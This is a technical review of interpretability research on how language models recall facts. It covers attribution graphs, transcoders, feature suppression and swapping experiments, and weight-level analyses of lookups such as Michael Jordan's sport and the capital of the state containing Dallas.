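The CLTs for Anthropic's own models are not public, so most outside researchers use an open library, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025). It builds, prunes and displays attribution graphs, and steers the features in them. It handles models with up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open work stopped at 2 billion. By default it traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those cover 95% of the probability. A user can also trace the difference between two scores, such as "basketball" minus "football", which cancels out features that promote both sports equally.

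The *circuit-tracer* library accepts cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), but for many models it has only per-layer transcoders. Its package page lists a CLT for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which is far larger than the other models with listed CLTs. In a comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, the average path from a token to the output had 3.7 steps in graphs from per-layer transcoders and 2.3 in graphs from a CLT. Graphs from per-layer transcoders still suit questions about the MLP account better because they keep each layer's contribution separate.

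Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* makes the method available in a web browser. Its graphs for Gemma 2 2B use per-layer transcoders from Google DeepMind, which have about 16,000 features per layer. That is probably too few for most athletes to have their own feature.

The library's default form of steering, iterative patching, is also less suitable for testing a graph. It recalculates the features inside the patched layers after each change. This captures knock-on effects that constrained patching blocks, but it repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations, so errors can build up. It also relies on the transcoders to predict those effects, even though the accuracy of their predictions is part of what the experiment should test. Hanna and colleagues include constrained patching as an option.

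## Tracing a one-step fact, from Michael Jordan to basketball

Ameisen and colleagues built an attribution graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which their 18-layer model completes with "basketball" (65% confidence). They used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), grouped its features by hand, and then suppressed some of the groups in the original model. The graph traces the fact from the name to the answer, though only for one prompt in a small model.

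### Two routes to the answer

One route starts at the words "plays" and "sport", which activate features for sport and features that promote naming a sport. These features raise the scores of "basketball", "football" and other sports. The other route starts at the name. Features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities activate features related to basketball, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

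The name features and the features for "sport of" or "game of" also have direct edges to "basketball". On a direct edge, attention heads carry a feature's output to the last token, where it raises the answer's score without activating any other feature. Such an edge could be large because the feature's decoder direction already contains information about basketball and the heads copy it. That would support the enrichment and extraction claims of the MLP account. But the direction could also represent only the player's identity, with the heads' weights supplying the link to the sport, as in the heads that Geva, Bastings and colleagues found, which would count against the strict storage claim.

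The CLT's features also write to later layers, so a direct edge from a layer 1 feature may include basketball information that later MLP layers add at "Jordan" in the original model.

The simplified diagram groups features by meaning, so it cannot show whether the basketball features are active at "Jordan" or at "of". Activity at "Jordan" would support the enrichment claim, while activity at "of" would suggest that MLP layers there compute the sport from the player's identity.

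### Suppressing one route at a time

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed either the name features or the sport features, the score of "basketball" changed a lot, while the other group of features changed comparatively little. They concluded that the two routes run in parallel. Suppressing the features for discussions of basketball also strongly affected the answer, so the name seems to act partly through this intermediate step.

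Half of the evidence for parallel routes follows from the architecture, because a change at "sport" cannot affect the earlier token "Jordan". The other half is more informative because the model could already have used the name to favour basketball by the time it processed "sport". Even so, the sport features changed little without the name features.

The experiment also froze the attention patterns, so it could not detect a head that attends to "Jordan" only when the question is about sport. In Pythia-2.8b, Chughtai and colleagues found a few heads whose attention to the subject depends on the question. One attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or city. They considered this mechanism relatively unimportant in their examples, but it would connect the two routes in a way the graph cannot show.

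### The features at "Jordan"

The group labeled "Michael Jordan" is mixed. It contains features that respond to "Michael", a feature for the pair "Michael Jordan", features for other celebrities, and features that respond to both Michael Jordan and unrelated concepts. One of the last kind is more active on the word "synergy" than on the player's name. Ameisen and colleagues included such features if they were relevant to this prompt, and they call the model's way of gathering information about Jordan complex.

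The feature for the name pair is in layer 1, the first layer of this model with an MLP. Attention must already have brought information about "Michael" to "Jordan" by that layer. This fits the part of the MLP account in which the model assembles the entity at the last token of its name, but recognising a name early does not mean the model has also retrieved the player's sport.

The "synergy" feature can't be a clean key-value entry for one fact, because its encoder direction, which serves as the key, matches two unrelated inputs. Whatever the feature writes for Michael Jordan, it also writes, more strongly, for "synergy". The model could still recall the fact reliably if several such features have different unrelated triggers but all promote basketball when the name appears. That would refine the key-value claim, because the lookup would depend on a combination of loosely matching keys.

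### How weak contributions add up

Chughtai and colleagues had already found a similar division of labour in Pythia-2.8b without learned features. They studied 106 prompts about ten kinds of fact, including athletes' sports and the locations of landmarks. Because the residual stream is a sum, they could calculate how much each head or layer directly adds to the score of any token, and how much of a head's contribution comes from each earlier word.

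They called a head a subject head if, on average, it drew more than ten times as much of the answer's score from the subject as from the words that specify the attribute. Relation heads did the reverse, and mixed heads fell in between. Across all the prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%, not counting several components that lowered it.

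The contributions of one mixed head, head 15 in layer 22, show how this works on the Michael Jordan prompt:

| Output token | From the name | From "plays the sport of" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 0.397 | 1.026 | 1.427 |
| games | about 0.27 | 1.082 | 1.354 |
| sports | 0.344 | 0.990 | 1.340 |

The 0.27 is the total for "games" minus the contribution from the question. The other rows don't add up exactly, probably because of rounding and small contributions from other tokens.

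With the question alone, this head would favour "games" over "basketball" by 0.056. The name adds about 0.13 more to "basketball" than to "games", which puts "basketball" ahead by 0.073. Because a word's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, this lead makes "basketball" only $e^{0.073} \approx 1.08$ times as likely as "games". Ten contributions of the same size would make it $e^{0.73} \approx 2.1$ times as likely.

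Some heads contribute more to a wrong word than to "basketball". On the same prompt, head 30 in layer 17 contributes most to "players", and head 25 in layer 18 to "skating". The most important relation head contributes most to "games", and more to "soccer", "tennis" and "football" than to "basketball". All of these heads still raise the score of "basketball", so they help the right answer.

The graph for the 18-layer model shows broadly the same pattern. Its features that promote naming a sport have much the same role as the MLP layers at the last token of Pythia-2.8b. Both studies therefore refine the extraction claim.

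They differ in how much the name favours basketball over other sports. The basketball features in the 18-layer model lower the score of "football", while the name's contribution through head 15 raises it by 0.354, almost as much as it raises the score of "basketball". These results need not contradict each other, because a head's output may combine many features, some of which favour all sports.

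Chughtai and colleagues also removed each type of component's direct contribution to the output. On the sport prompts, the model's prediction loss rose by 17% without the subject heads, 254% without the relation heads, 346% without the mixed heads and 483% without the MLP layers. The 17% rise reflects only part of the name's effect, because seven of the ten heads that contribute most to the right sport are mixed heads, which also carry information from the name.

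The separation between the routes may not hold in larger models. In Pythia-6.9b, one relation head favours "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the words of the question. Blocking attention from those words to the subject stopped the head from favouring the right sport. Information about the player had evidently already reached words such as "sport", so in this model the question's words carry some of the fact to the answer.

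### When the answer depends on the year

Some facts also depend on the date. The answer to "Who won the MTV Europe Music Award for Best Video?" changes from year to year, so the model has to combine the award with a year. In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) searched Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-4B for the features involved, using a separate transcoder for each layer.

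Researchers built attribution graphs for questions about sport, politics and culture that began with a year from 2020 to 2024 and that the model answered confidently. They then selected only the features that were active on the year itself. In Gemma 2 2B, the main model, 31 features appeared for every year, mostly in layers 4 to 7, with labels such as "years starting with the number 20". About 40 more appeared consistently for each particular year.

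Some of the features for particular years capture more than the digits. One in layer 7 is labelled "coronavirus pandemic", and the label of another, in layer 14, mentions stock markets and economic indicators. Govindan and colleagues tested such features on people, places and events from 2015 to 2024 and found that they were active mainly on those from a particular period. These features have recognisable triggers, which fits the key-value claim for learned features. They also extend the idea of enrichment, which the MLP account places at the subject, because they are active at the year.

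In a question that starts "In 2024", the features at "2024" can't depend on the award, which comes later. A later step has to combine the two, and simple addition is not always enough. Suppose team A won the cup in 2020 and the league in 2021, while team B won the league in 2020 and the cup in 2021. If the competition contributes $c$ and the year contributes $y$ to A's lead over B, the right answers require

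$$c_{\text{cup}} + y_{2020} > 0, \qquad c_{\text{league}} + y_{2021} > 0$$

$$c_{\text{cup}} + y_{2021} < 0, \qquad c_{\text{league}} + y_{2020} < 0$$

Together, the first two conditions require the sum of all four contributions to be positive, and the last two require it to be negative, so no values can satisfy them all. Some part of the model must therefore respond to the combination of competition and year. This could be an MLP layer or an attention head that changes where it attends. Ameisen and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why a model needs intermediate features to add two numbers. The Michael Jordan prompt avoids the problem because the name strongly favours only one sport, so it is enough for the question to favour sports in general.

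To find out whether the model uses the 31 shared features, Govindan and colleagues replaced each activation $n$ with $-2(1 + n)$ at nearly every token. This is much stronger than switching the features off, because an activation of 3 becomes −8 and even an inactive feature becomes −2. They scored the answers with F1, which measures overlap with the expected answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Gemma 2 2B, questions about 2020 to 2024 | F1 |
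|---|---|
| Question names the year | 0.90–0.93 |
| Same, with 31 random features changed | 0.74–0.83 |
| Same, with the 31 shared year features changed | 0.30–0.49 |
| Question says "recently" instead | 0.43–0.55 |

Changing the shared features had a far larger effect than changing the random ones. But for every year, it lowered the score below the score for questions with "recently", so the intervention did more than make the model ignore the date. Changing only the five most important features did less damage, with F1 staying between 0.56 and 0.67, and the model no longer clearly preferred the answer for the stated year to the one it gave for "recently".

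The evidence is weaker in the other two models. In Qwen3-4B, changing the shared year features lowered F1 from about 0.9 to between 0.40 and 0.49, but changing a control set lowered it almost as much, to between 0.38 and 0.54. Changing the year features also lowered Qwen's F1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 0.515 to 0.310, while Gemma's score did not fall. In Llama 3.2 1B, changing the control set lowered F1 almost to zero, far more than changing the year features did. The drop in F1 in these two models is therefore weak evidence that the year features are specific to time.

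Govindan and colleagues then tried to make Gemma answer for a chosen year by amplifying that year's features on questions containing the word "recently". F1 rose from 0.02–0.09 to 0.09–0.21, still well below the 0.15–0.42 it reached when the year was in the question. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the change in probability. Its text reports shifts of 0.002 to 0.011, but its main steering table implies shifts of zero to about 0.14.

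The features therefore seem to help Gemma use a stated year, but amplifying them rarely retrieves that year's fact. Govindan and colleagues suggest that the word "recently" still pulls the answer towards another date, and that amplifying the features across almost the whole prompt may blur the information. They add that if some attention heads attend to a year in the prompt, amplifying MLP features may not give those heads a suitable token.

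## Does MLP lookup reduce to links between features?

In the simplest version of the lookup, each entity has one feature. A "Michael Jordan" feature at the token "Jordan" becomes active when both parts of the name are present, and its output weights write attributes such as basketball and the Chicago Bulls to the residual stream. Each fact is a single link between an entity feature and an attribute feature. The link has the same weight on every prompt, and changing it changes only that fact. This is the strongest form of the key-value claim for learned features. The attribution graph for the Michael Jordan prompt can't show whether this claim is true, because the graph covers one prompt and its "Michael Jordan" node is a mixed group of features.

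### Where Pythia-2.8b looks up an athlete's sport

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain such a lookup neuron by neuron. They asked Pythia-2.8b which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays, after one worked example about golf. They used only athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football and for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. This selection probably included some athletes whose sport the model guessed correctly rather than recalled.

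The Google DeepMind researchers first narrowed down where the lookup happens. One attention head in layer 16 moved much of the information about the sport from the athlete's name to the end of the prompt. They combined this head's weights with the model's output directions for the three sports to get a fixed linear readout of the sport. Replacing everything the model does from layer 16 onwards with this readout lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98%.

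The researchers then applied the same readout to earlier layers, and by layer 6 it was right about 90% of the time. It also worked fairly well when the model saw only the athlete's name. Replacing all attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages had little effect on its accuracy. With these simplifications combined, the readout was right for 85% of athletes after layer 6, and for up to 94% when they included more MLP layers.

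For two-token names, a sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname could also replace the first two layers. MLP layers 2 to 6 turned this sum into the right sport for 86% of the names in a filtered set, where guessing would get about a third right. This strongly supports the enrichment claim that attention brings the parts of the name together and MLP layers at the name's last token then produce the attribute.

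### Why a "basketball" unit can't read the name directly

The sum of two name vectors limits what any single neuron or transcoder feature can do with it. Such a unit takes the dot product of its input weights with the sum and adds a bias, so each part of the name makes a fixed contribution to the pre-activation $h$, whatever the other part is. It follows that

$$h(\text{Michael Jordan}) + h(\text{Tim Duncan}) = h(\text{Michael Duncan}) + h(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

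because both sides contain the same four contributions and the bias twice. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, so a "basketball" unit should have a positive pre-activation for each of them. The left side is then positive, and at least one term on the right must be positive too. The unit will therefore also respond to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan.

Ameisen and colleagues prove this for addition and call it the parallelogram constraint. A unit for "the sum is 5" that responds to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Google DeepMind's team had already made the same argument using the example of the two basketball players.

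Suppose "Michael" contributes 1.0, "Tim" 0.6, "Jordan" 0.8 and "Duncan" 0.7:

| Name | $h$ with bias −1.2 | $h$ with bias −1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Tim Duncan | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Michael Duncan | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Tim Jordan | 0.2 | 0.0 |

With a bias of −1.2, the unit responds to all four names. Lowering the bias enough to stop the unit responding to Tim Jordan also stops it responding to Tim Duncan, but it still responds to Michael Duncan.

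The constraint does not rule out a unit that responds to one person. If "Michael" and "Jordan" each contribute 1 and the bias is −1.5, the unit responds only when both names are present. A layer with one such unit per player could write "basketball" to the residual stream in a single step, since each unit can write the same direction. But a unit that responds to basketball players as a group has to read from earlier units that have already combined the names. The basketball features in the Michael Jordan graph are therefore what one would expect after an intermediate step, although the constraint doesn't determine what that step looks like. The constraint also holds exactly only when the input is a plain sum, and the first layers of Pythia-2.8b produce only approximately that.

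### Two hypotheses about the neurons

Nanda and colleagues first hypothesized that individual neurons in layers 2 to 6 each detect combinations of name tokens and write every known fact about the athlete, without using the results of other MLP layers. This is close to the one-feature-per-entity idea. Several neurons could together look up the facts about one athlete, and each neuron could help look up facts about many athletes.

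Three experiments went against this. In the first, the Google DeepMind team cancelled the connections from each MLP layer to later MLP layers while leaving the route to the attention heads intact. Performance dropped significantly, especially for connections that start at layer 2, so later layers seem to build on earlier ones. (They might also just rely on layer 2 to transform the name vectors in some fixed way.)

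The second experiment used nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan. The team replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its average and recorded how much the probability of each right answer changed. If the same neurons wrote every fact, the neurons that mattered for one fact should have mattered for the others. The correlations between facts were very low, except for a moderate one between the year of his NBA draft and the year of an Olympic Games, perhaps because both answers are years.

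For the third, the team measured how far a neuron departs from the parallelogram equation:

$$h(\text{Michael Jordan}) - h(\text{Michael Smith}) - h(\text{Keith Jordan}) + h(\text{Keith Smith})$$

The result is zero if the neuron only adds up the parts of the name, and positive if it responds specifically to the combination. For neurons that directly affect the sport readout, a median of about 23% of this excess came from the neuron's own nonlinear function. Most of it was already present in the neuron's input, so earlier layers must have combined the parts of the name. The team warns against relying too heavily on this finding because the experiment was complex and involved many subjective choices.

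These findings rule out the simple version for neurons, but the second finding is compatible with a version for features. Suppose one neuron writes "basketball" for Michael Jordan and another writes "Chicago". Removing each neuron affects a different fact, so their effects on the two facts don't match. A transcoder could still represent both neurons with a single "Michael Jordan" feature that writes the sum of their outputs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes features of roughly this kind and could rebuild each one's output direction from four neurons.

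The team's second hypothesis was that early MLP layers scramble the name into a nearly unique code, so that Michael Jordan no longer resembles other Michaels, and later layers look up the code. The scrambling would treat famous and unknown names alike. The layers do break up the sum, with MLP outputs 60% to 70% of the way to having no trace of the additive structure. But the athlete's sport became gradually easier to read through layers 2 to 4, whereas a pure code should contain no information about it. Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones as early as layer 1. The strict version of the hypothesis is therefore false, while a looser version, in which scrambling and lookup overlap, proved very hard to confirm or refute.

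One neuron in layer 5 did have a recognisable role. It was more active on a random baseball player than on a random athlete from the other two sports 89.3% of the time, and replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. It partly strengthened a baseball signal that was already there, but it still separated the two groups 83% of the time after the team removed the directions associated with that signal from its input weights. Its meaning was less clear outside lists of athletes, where it also responded to "External" in the heading "External Links".

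### Why the team gave up on the neurons

Nanda and colleagues stopped after the equivalent of six or seven months of full-time work. They came to suspect that the lookup has no further structure to find. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help to infer that George Brett plays baseball, so the model has to memorise each case, and there is no reason for training to produce tidy intermediate steps. They also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of integers, and found these no easier to interpret even though they knew all the data. They advised treating the early MLP layers as a lookup table and studying its output.

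The argument is plausible for arbitrary facts, but the experiments can't establish it. With 1,500 facts and five layers of about 10,000 neurons each, many different explanations would fit the data. A model could also have one recognisable unit per athlete even if no rule connects athletes to sports. The team thought this would use neurons inefficiently, but that is less of a problem for features because there can be far more of them than neurons.

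Nanda and colleagues doubted that SAEs would solve the problem. They wrote that a very wide SAE might learn a "Michael Jordan" feature, but that finding it would not explain how the weights produce it. In a later comment on the post, Nanda called the results fairly negative and named transcoders as an alternative worth pursuing.

### An idealized link from entity to attribute

Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, sets out how the lookup would work with features. The first matrix of an MLP layer combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into a "Michael Jordan" feature, and the nonlinear function removes weak, spurious activations. The second matrix then writes the attributes. If $z_i$ is the activation of entity feature $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight from it to attribute $k$, the output is

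$$y_k = \sum_i z_i\, w_{ik}$$

Suppose only the "Michael Jordan" feature is active, with a value of 2, and its weights to "basketball", "Chicago Bulls" and "baseball" are 1.5, 1 and 0. The outputs are then 3, 2 and 0. Beckmann calls this feature recall, because an active feature retrieves the associations stored in its weights. He contrasts it with feature combination, in which many inputs together produce one output, as when an image model detects a circle from several edges.

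The paper is a philosophical argument and reports no experiments. It idealizes the account in *Fact Finding* by placing both the combination and the retrieval in a single MLP layer, whereas Nanda and colleagues found that the lookup in Pythia-2.8b depends on several layers working in sequence. Beckmann also represents each feature as one neuron for simplicity. He argues that superposition doesn't undermine the account, because the second matrix can map a pattern across many neurons to an output as well as it maps a single neuron. That is correct, but a fixed link also requires one feature's effect on another to stay the same across prompts, and the neurons' separate nonlinearities can prevent this, as Dunefsky and colleagues pointed out.

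There is a further difficulty, which Beckmann discusses. Every matrix multiplication fits both descriptions, so the formula can't reveal whether a layer recalls or combines. He proposes measuring how far the weights into an output feature are concentrated on one input:

$$CR_k = \frac{\max_i |w_{ik}|}{\sum_i |w_{ik}|}$$

A value near 1 would suggest recall, and a value near 0 would suggest combination. Researchers would need to calculate it between learned features, such as those of a transcoder, and he leaves that test to future work.

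The ratio would give the wrong result for shared attributes. If 1,000 basketball players each have a feature with the same weight to "basketball", the ratio is 0.001, which suggests combination, even though any one player's feature is enough to retrieve the sport. Beckmann mentions a variant that multiplies each weight by the input's activation on a given prompt. This variant would give 1 if only the Michael Jordan feature were active, but it describes one prompt at a time, so it loses the generality that made the weights attractive.

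### Virtual weights and interference

Transcoders make it possible to calculate the link itself. Between two features at the same token, it is the dot product of the first feature's decoder direction with the second's encoder direction, which Ameisen and colleagues call a virtual weight. For a feature of a cross-layer transcoder, the virtual weight adds up all the decoder directions that the feature writes before the target reads:

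$$V_{s \to t} = \Big(\sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} d_s^{\ell}\Big) \cdot k_t$$

Here $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers where the source $s$ and the target $t$ read their input. If the strong hypothesis is right, $V$ should be large from "Michael Jordan" to "basketball" and close to zero from "Michael Jordan" to "baseball".

A virtual weight covers only the direct path through one token's residual stream. It can represent the step from the name to an attribute at "Jordan", which is part of enrichment, but not the step from "Jordan" to "of", where attention heads move the information. One can calculate a similar weight for the path through each head, but its effect on a prompt also depends on how strongly the head attends to the name.

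The bigger problem is interference. All features share one residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features, so most pairs have a nonzero virtual weight, including pairs that are never active together. Pythia-2.8b's residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, and two random unit vectors in a space of that size typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{2560} \approx 0.02$. Among a million random unit vectors, the one closest to a given feature would have a dot product of about 0.1 with it, so a real link with a weight of 0.05 couldn't be distinguished from accidental ones by its weight.

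Ameisen and colleagues encountered this problem with a feature in their 18-layer model that promotes names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. Such a weight has no effect if the two features are never active on the same text. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the problem central to moving from explanations of single prompts to general ones. They report that Anthropic's researchers turned to attribution graphs mainly to avoid it.

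### Correcting for features that never meet

One remedy is to reduce the weight between features that are rarely active together. Ameisen and colleagues do this with target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

$$V_{s \to t}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{s \to t}$$

The averages run over a large body of text, and $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target features. The fraction is the average activation of the source on tokens where the target is active, with more weight on tokens where the target is strongly active. It is zero if the two features are never active together.

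Suppose a "basketball" feature is active on 100 tokens in a body of text, always at 1, and three earlier features have these links to it:

| Source feature | Virtual weight | Activity on the 100 tokens | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| isotopes | 0.8 | never active | 0 |
| Michael Jordan | 0.5 | active at 2 on 10 tokens | 0.10 |
| NBA | 0.2 | active at 2 on 80 tokens | 0.32 |

The correction removes the accidental link from "isotopes". It also ranks "NBA" above "Michael Jordan", even though "Michael Jordan" has the larger virtual weight, because the league appears more often than the player in texts that activate "basketball". A little-known player with an equally large virtual weight would have a corrected weight close to zero.

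In the real example, ranking by TWERA made many more of the game feature's connections interpretable. It kept links from a similar feature and from an Ultimate frisbee feature, and filtered out many unrelated links. But some extremely small virtual weights received high TWERA values, so the correction does more than remove interference. *Circuit Insights* (2025) makes the related criticism that the result depends on the text used to measure how often features are active together.

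This dependence is a particular problem for factual recall. Texts about Michael Jordan usually mention basketball, so the "Michael Jordan" and "basketball" features will often be active together whether or not the weight between them stores the fact. A tiny accidental weight could then look like a stored fact. TWERA also handles suppression badly. If a "basketball" feature suppresses a "football" feature, the two are rarely active together and the link disappears from the ranking.

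Restricting the inputs can work better. Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features of Claude 3.5 Haiku that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-digit additions. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both fed features that promote a number ending in 5. These links hold across many prompts, and supporting the strong hypothesis for facts would require the same kind of evidence.

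A similar map for athletes could start from the features active on a fixed list of names. The map would be harder to read because researchers can't check the label "basketball" on every possible case. Ameisen and colleagues found most connections between features hard to understand outside a few areas such as addition.

The evidence about recall is therefore stronger for single prompts than for the weights in general. The suppression experiments on the Michael Jordan prompt support a chain from entity to attribute on that prompt. They don't establish that one fixed link produces the attribute, because the graph's edges combine virtual weights with whatever information attention moved. The virtual weights are also the transcoder's, and the original model might compute the same outputs differently.

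### Changing one link to change one fact

Editing would test the link more directly. If the fact about Michael Jordan's sport is one weight, changing that weight should change the model's answer about his sport on every prompt, without changing its answers about his team or anyone else's sport. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) lists four standard requirements for an edit: only the intended fact should change, the edit should affect few parameters, the new fact should hold when the question is rephrased, and the model should otherwise work as well as before.

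Switching off a feature is a weaker test. When Templeton and colleagues set the Kobe Bryant feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to zero, they cut all its outgoing links at once. Under the strong hypothesis, this should remove his team, his sport and everything else the feature writes. The test can therefore show whether an entity feature matters, but it can't separate one fact from another.

To remove a single link, one can take the attribute's encoder direction out of the entity's decoder direction. If $d$ is the decoder direction of "Michael Jordan" and $k_b$ the encoder direction of "basketball", the edited direction is

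$$d' = d - \frac{d \cdot k_b}{\|k_b\|^2}\, k_b$$

If $d = (2, 1)$, $k_b = (1, 0)$, and the encoder direction of "Chicago Bulls" is $(0.6, 0.8)$, both links have a weight of 2 before the edit. After the edit, $d' = (0, 1)$, so the link to "basketball" is zero, but the link to "Chicago Bulls" also falls, to 0.8, because the two attributes overlap. In this small example, changing $d$ to $(0, 2.5)$ instead would remove the first link and keep the second at 2. A real model has far more features than dimensions, so some other links will almost always shift. A failed edit could therefore mean either that the fact isn't a single link or that its link overlaps with others.

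The model may also store the fact in several places. Chughtai and colleagues found that several independent mechanisms add up to the right answer in Pythia-2.8b. If the same is true of the links between features, removing one link would lower the score for "basketball" without necessarily changing the answer.

In a comment on *Fact Finding*, Roger Dearnaley suggested retraining only MLP layers 2 to 6 with one athlete's sport changed, penalising every other change to the weights, and seeing which weights move. Repeating this for many athletes would indicate how widely each fact is spread through the model. Nanda replied that this can't show whether training edited the old fact or added a new one in another layer to cancel it. He made the same objection to ROME, Meng and colleagues' weight-editing method, which he thinks inserts "louder facts" that drown out the old ones.

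The objection also applies to edits that use features. *SCAN* (2026) identifies features in published transcoders and uses them to edit facts in Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, making many edits in sequence. It compares the method with six others, including fine-tuning and MEMIT, on three standard sets of facts. High scores on such tests would show that transcoder features are useful for editing, but an edit that overrides the old fact without removing it could score just as well. A better test of the strong hypothesis would remove the link to "basketball" without training the model to answer with another sport, and then check whether the model can still name the team Michael Jordan played for.

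## Tracing a two-step fact, from Dallas to Austin

The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" doesn't mention Texas. A model that completes it with "Austin" may first recall that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. It may also have learned from similar sentences in training to answer "Austin" whenever a text mentions both a capital and Dallas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt and found evidence of both.

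### Two routes and a shortcut

The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 30 million features and grouped the features in the graph by hand. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes naming a capital. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both feed into a "say Austin" group, which raises the score of "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas.

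The two routes might combine by simple addition. Texas features could make "Austin" and "Houston" more likely, while "say a capital" features make "Austin" and "Sacramento" more likely, so only "Austin" would get support from both. This would resemble the Michael Jordan prompt, where the question adds support for sports in general and the name adds support for basketball.

The first step fits easily with the MLP account, in which MLP layers at "Dallas" supply its attributes, including Texas. The second step is harder to place, because in that account facts about Texas are retrieved at the token "Texas", which this prompt doesn't contain. The model could look up the capital at "Dallas", in layers after those that supplied Texas, or attention could carry Texas to the last token, "is", where later layers look up the capital. The second option would require amending the extraction claim, in which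 attention carries the requested attribute itself. As with the Michael Jordan prompt, the simplified graph doesn't show at which token the second step happens.

### Suppressing one group at a time

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph in the original model by setting each group's activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. They chose the labels and groups before measuring any effects.

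Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital". The model then answered with other state capitals, as one would expect if it still represented the request for a capital but no longer represented the place. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

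The stability of the Texas features is more informative than the matching result for Michael Jordan, because "capital" comes before "Dallas" in the prompt and could have influenced what the model recalls about the city. Jordan's name comes before the question, so the question could not have had that effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to retrieve the state whether or not it is about to name a capital, which fits the enrichment claim. However, "state" also comes before "Dallas", and the experiment left it in place.

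The researchers used constrained patching, so some effects on other features had to agree with the graph. For this reason, they treat changes in the model's answers as the most important evidence.

### Replacing Texas with California

If the answer depends on a Texas step, replacing the Texas features with another state's should make the model name that state's capital. To find California features, Lindsey and colleagues built a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". It had the same layout, but with California features instead of Texas ones and "say Sacramento" instead of "say Austin". They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

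A memorised link from "capital" and "Dallas" to "Austin" could not produce this result, since the prompt still contained "Dallas". The model must have a later step that can turn a representation of a state into the name of its capital, even when the representation comes from another prompt. This experiment goes further than the one on Kobe Bryant in Claude 3 Sonnet, which made "Sacramento" less likely by removing a California feature but did not substitute another state.

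The team also swapped in features for places that are not US states, and these needed larger injections to change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into the mechanism that the prompt activates. The word "state" may also keep favouring the capitals of US states, which would make a foreign capital harder to produce. Either way, a swap that works only at high strength is weaker evidence about normal recall.

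The swap shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can get from a state to its capital on this prompt, but not how much of its usual answer depends on doing so. Suppose "Austin" normally gets a score of $t$ through the Texas features and $s$ through the shortcut. A researcher reverses the Texas features and injects California features at twice their usual strength. If California supports "Sacramento" as strongly as Texas supports "Austin", the new scores are

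$$\text{Austin} = s - t, \qquad \text{Sacramento} = 2t$$

and "Sacramento" wins whenever $3t > s$. With $t = 1.5$ and $s = 3.5$, it wins by 3 to 2, although 70% of the original score for "Austin" came through the shortcut.

A better guide would be the score for "Austin" that remains after setting the Texas features to exactly zero. Even this would probably overstate the shortcut, since some information about Texas may be in the error terms or in features that nobody labelled "Texas". The same ambiguity affects a result from *ADAG*, which traces the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with neurons instead of learned features. It reports that "Austin" was still the most likely answer, at 52.7%, after steering a group labelled "Dallas Texas".

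### A hundred questions in Gemma 2 2B

Lindsey and colleagues chose the Dallas prompt as a case where their method worked well, which they say happens on about a quarter of the prompts they try. Researchers later examined whether the intermediate step also appears in other models and on other questions. Anthropic reports using its open tools to study multi-step reasoning in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and Neuronpedia hosts a public graph of the Dallas prompt for Gemma 2 2B.

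*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* reports the largest search for the intermediate step, covering 100 two-step questions about capitals. The intermediate step is a US state in half of them and a country in the other half. The researchers built a graph for each question with per-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, kept roughly the 40 to 80 most influential nodes, and had GPT-5 mini describe and group the features. In 97 graphs, one of the groups represented the right state or country. In two of the other three, a human reviewer found suitable features that GPT-5 mini had not grouped. The last graph had no such features, though a weaker one could have been active and removed by the pruning.

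GPT-5 mini may have been biased toward finding a middle step, because it saw the prompt and the model's most likely answers and was instructed to keep groups that represent an intermediate reasoning step. It was also instructed to base group names on the feature descriptions and not on the prompt, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

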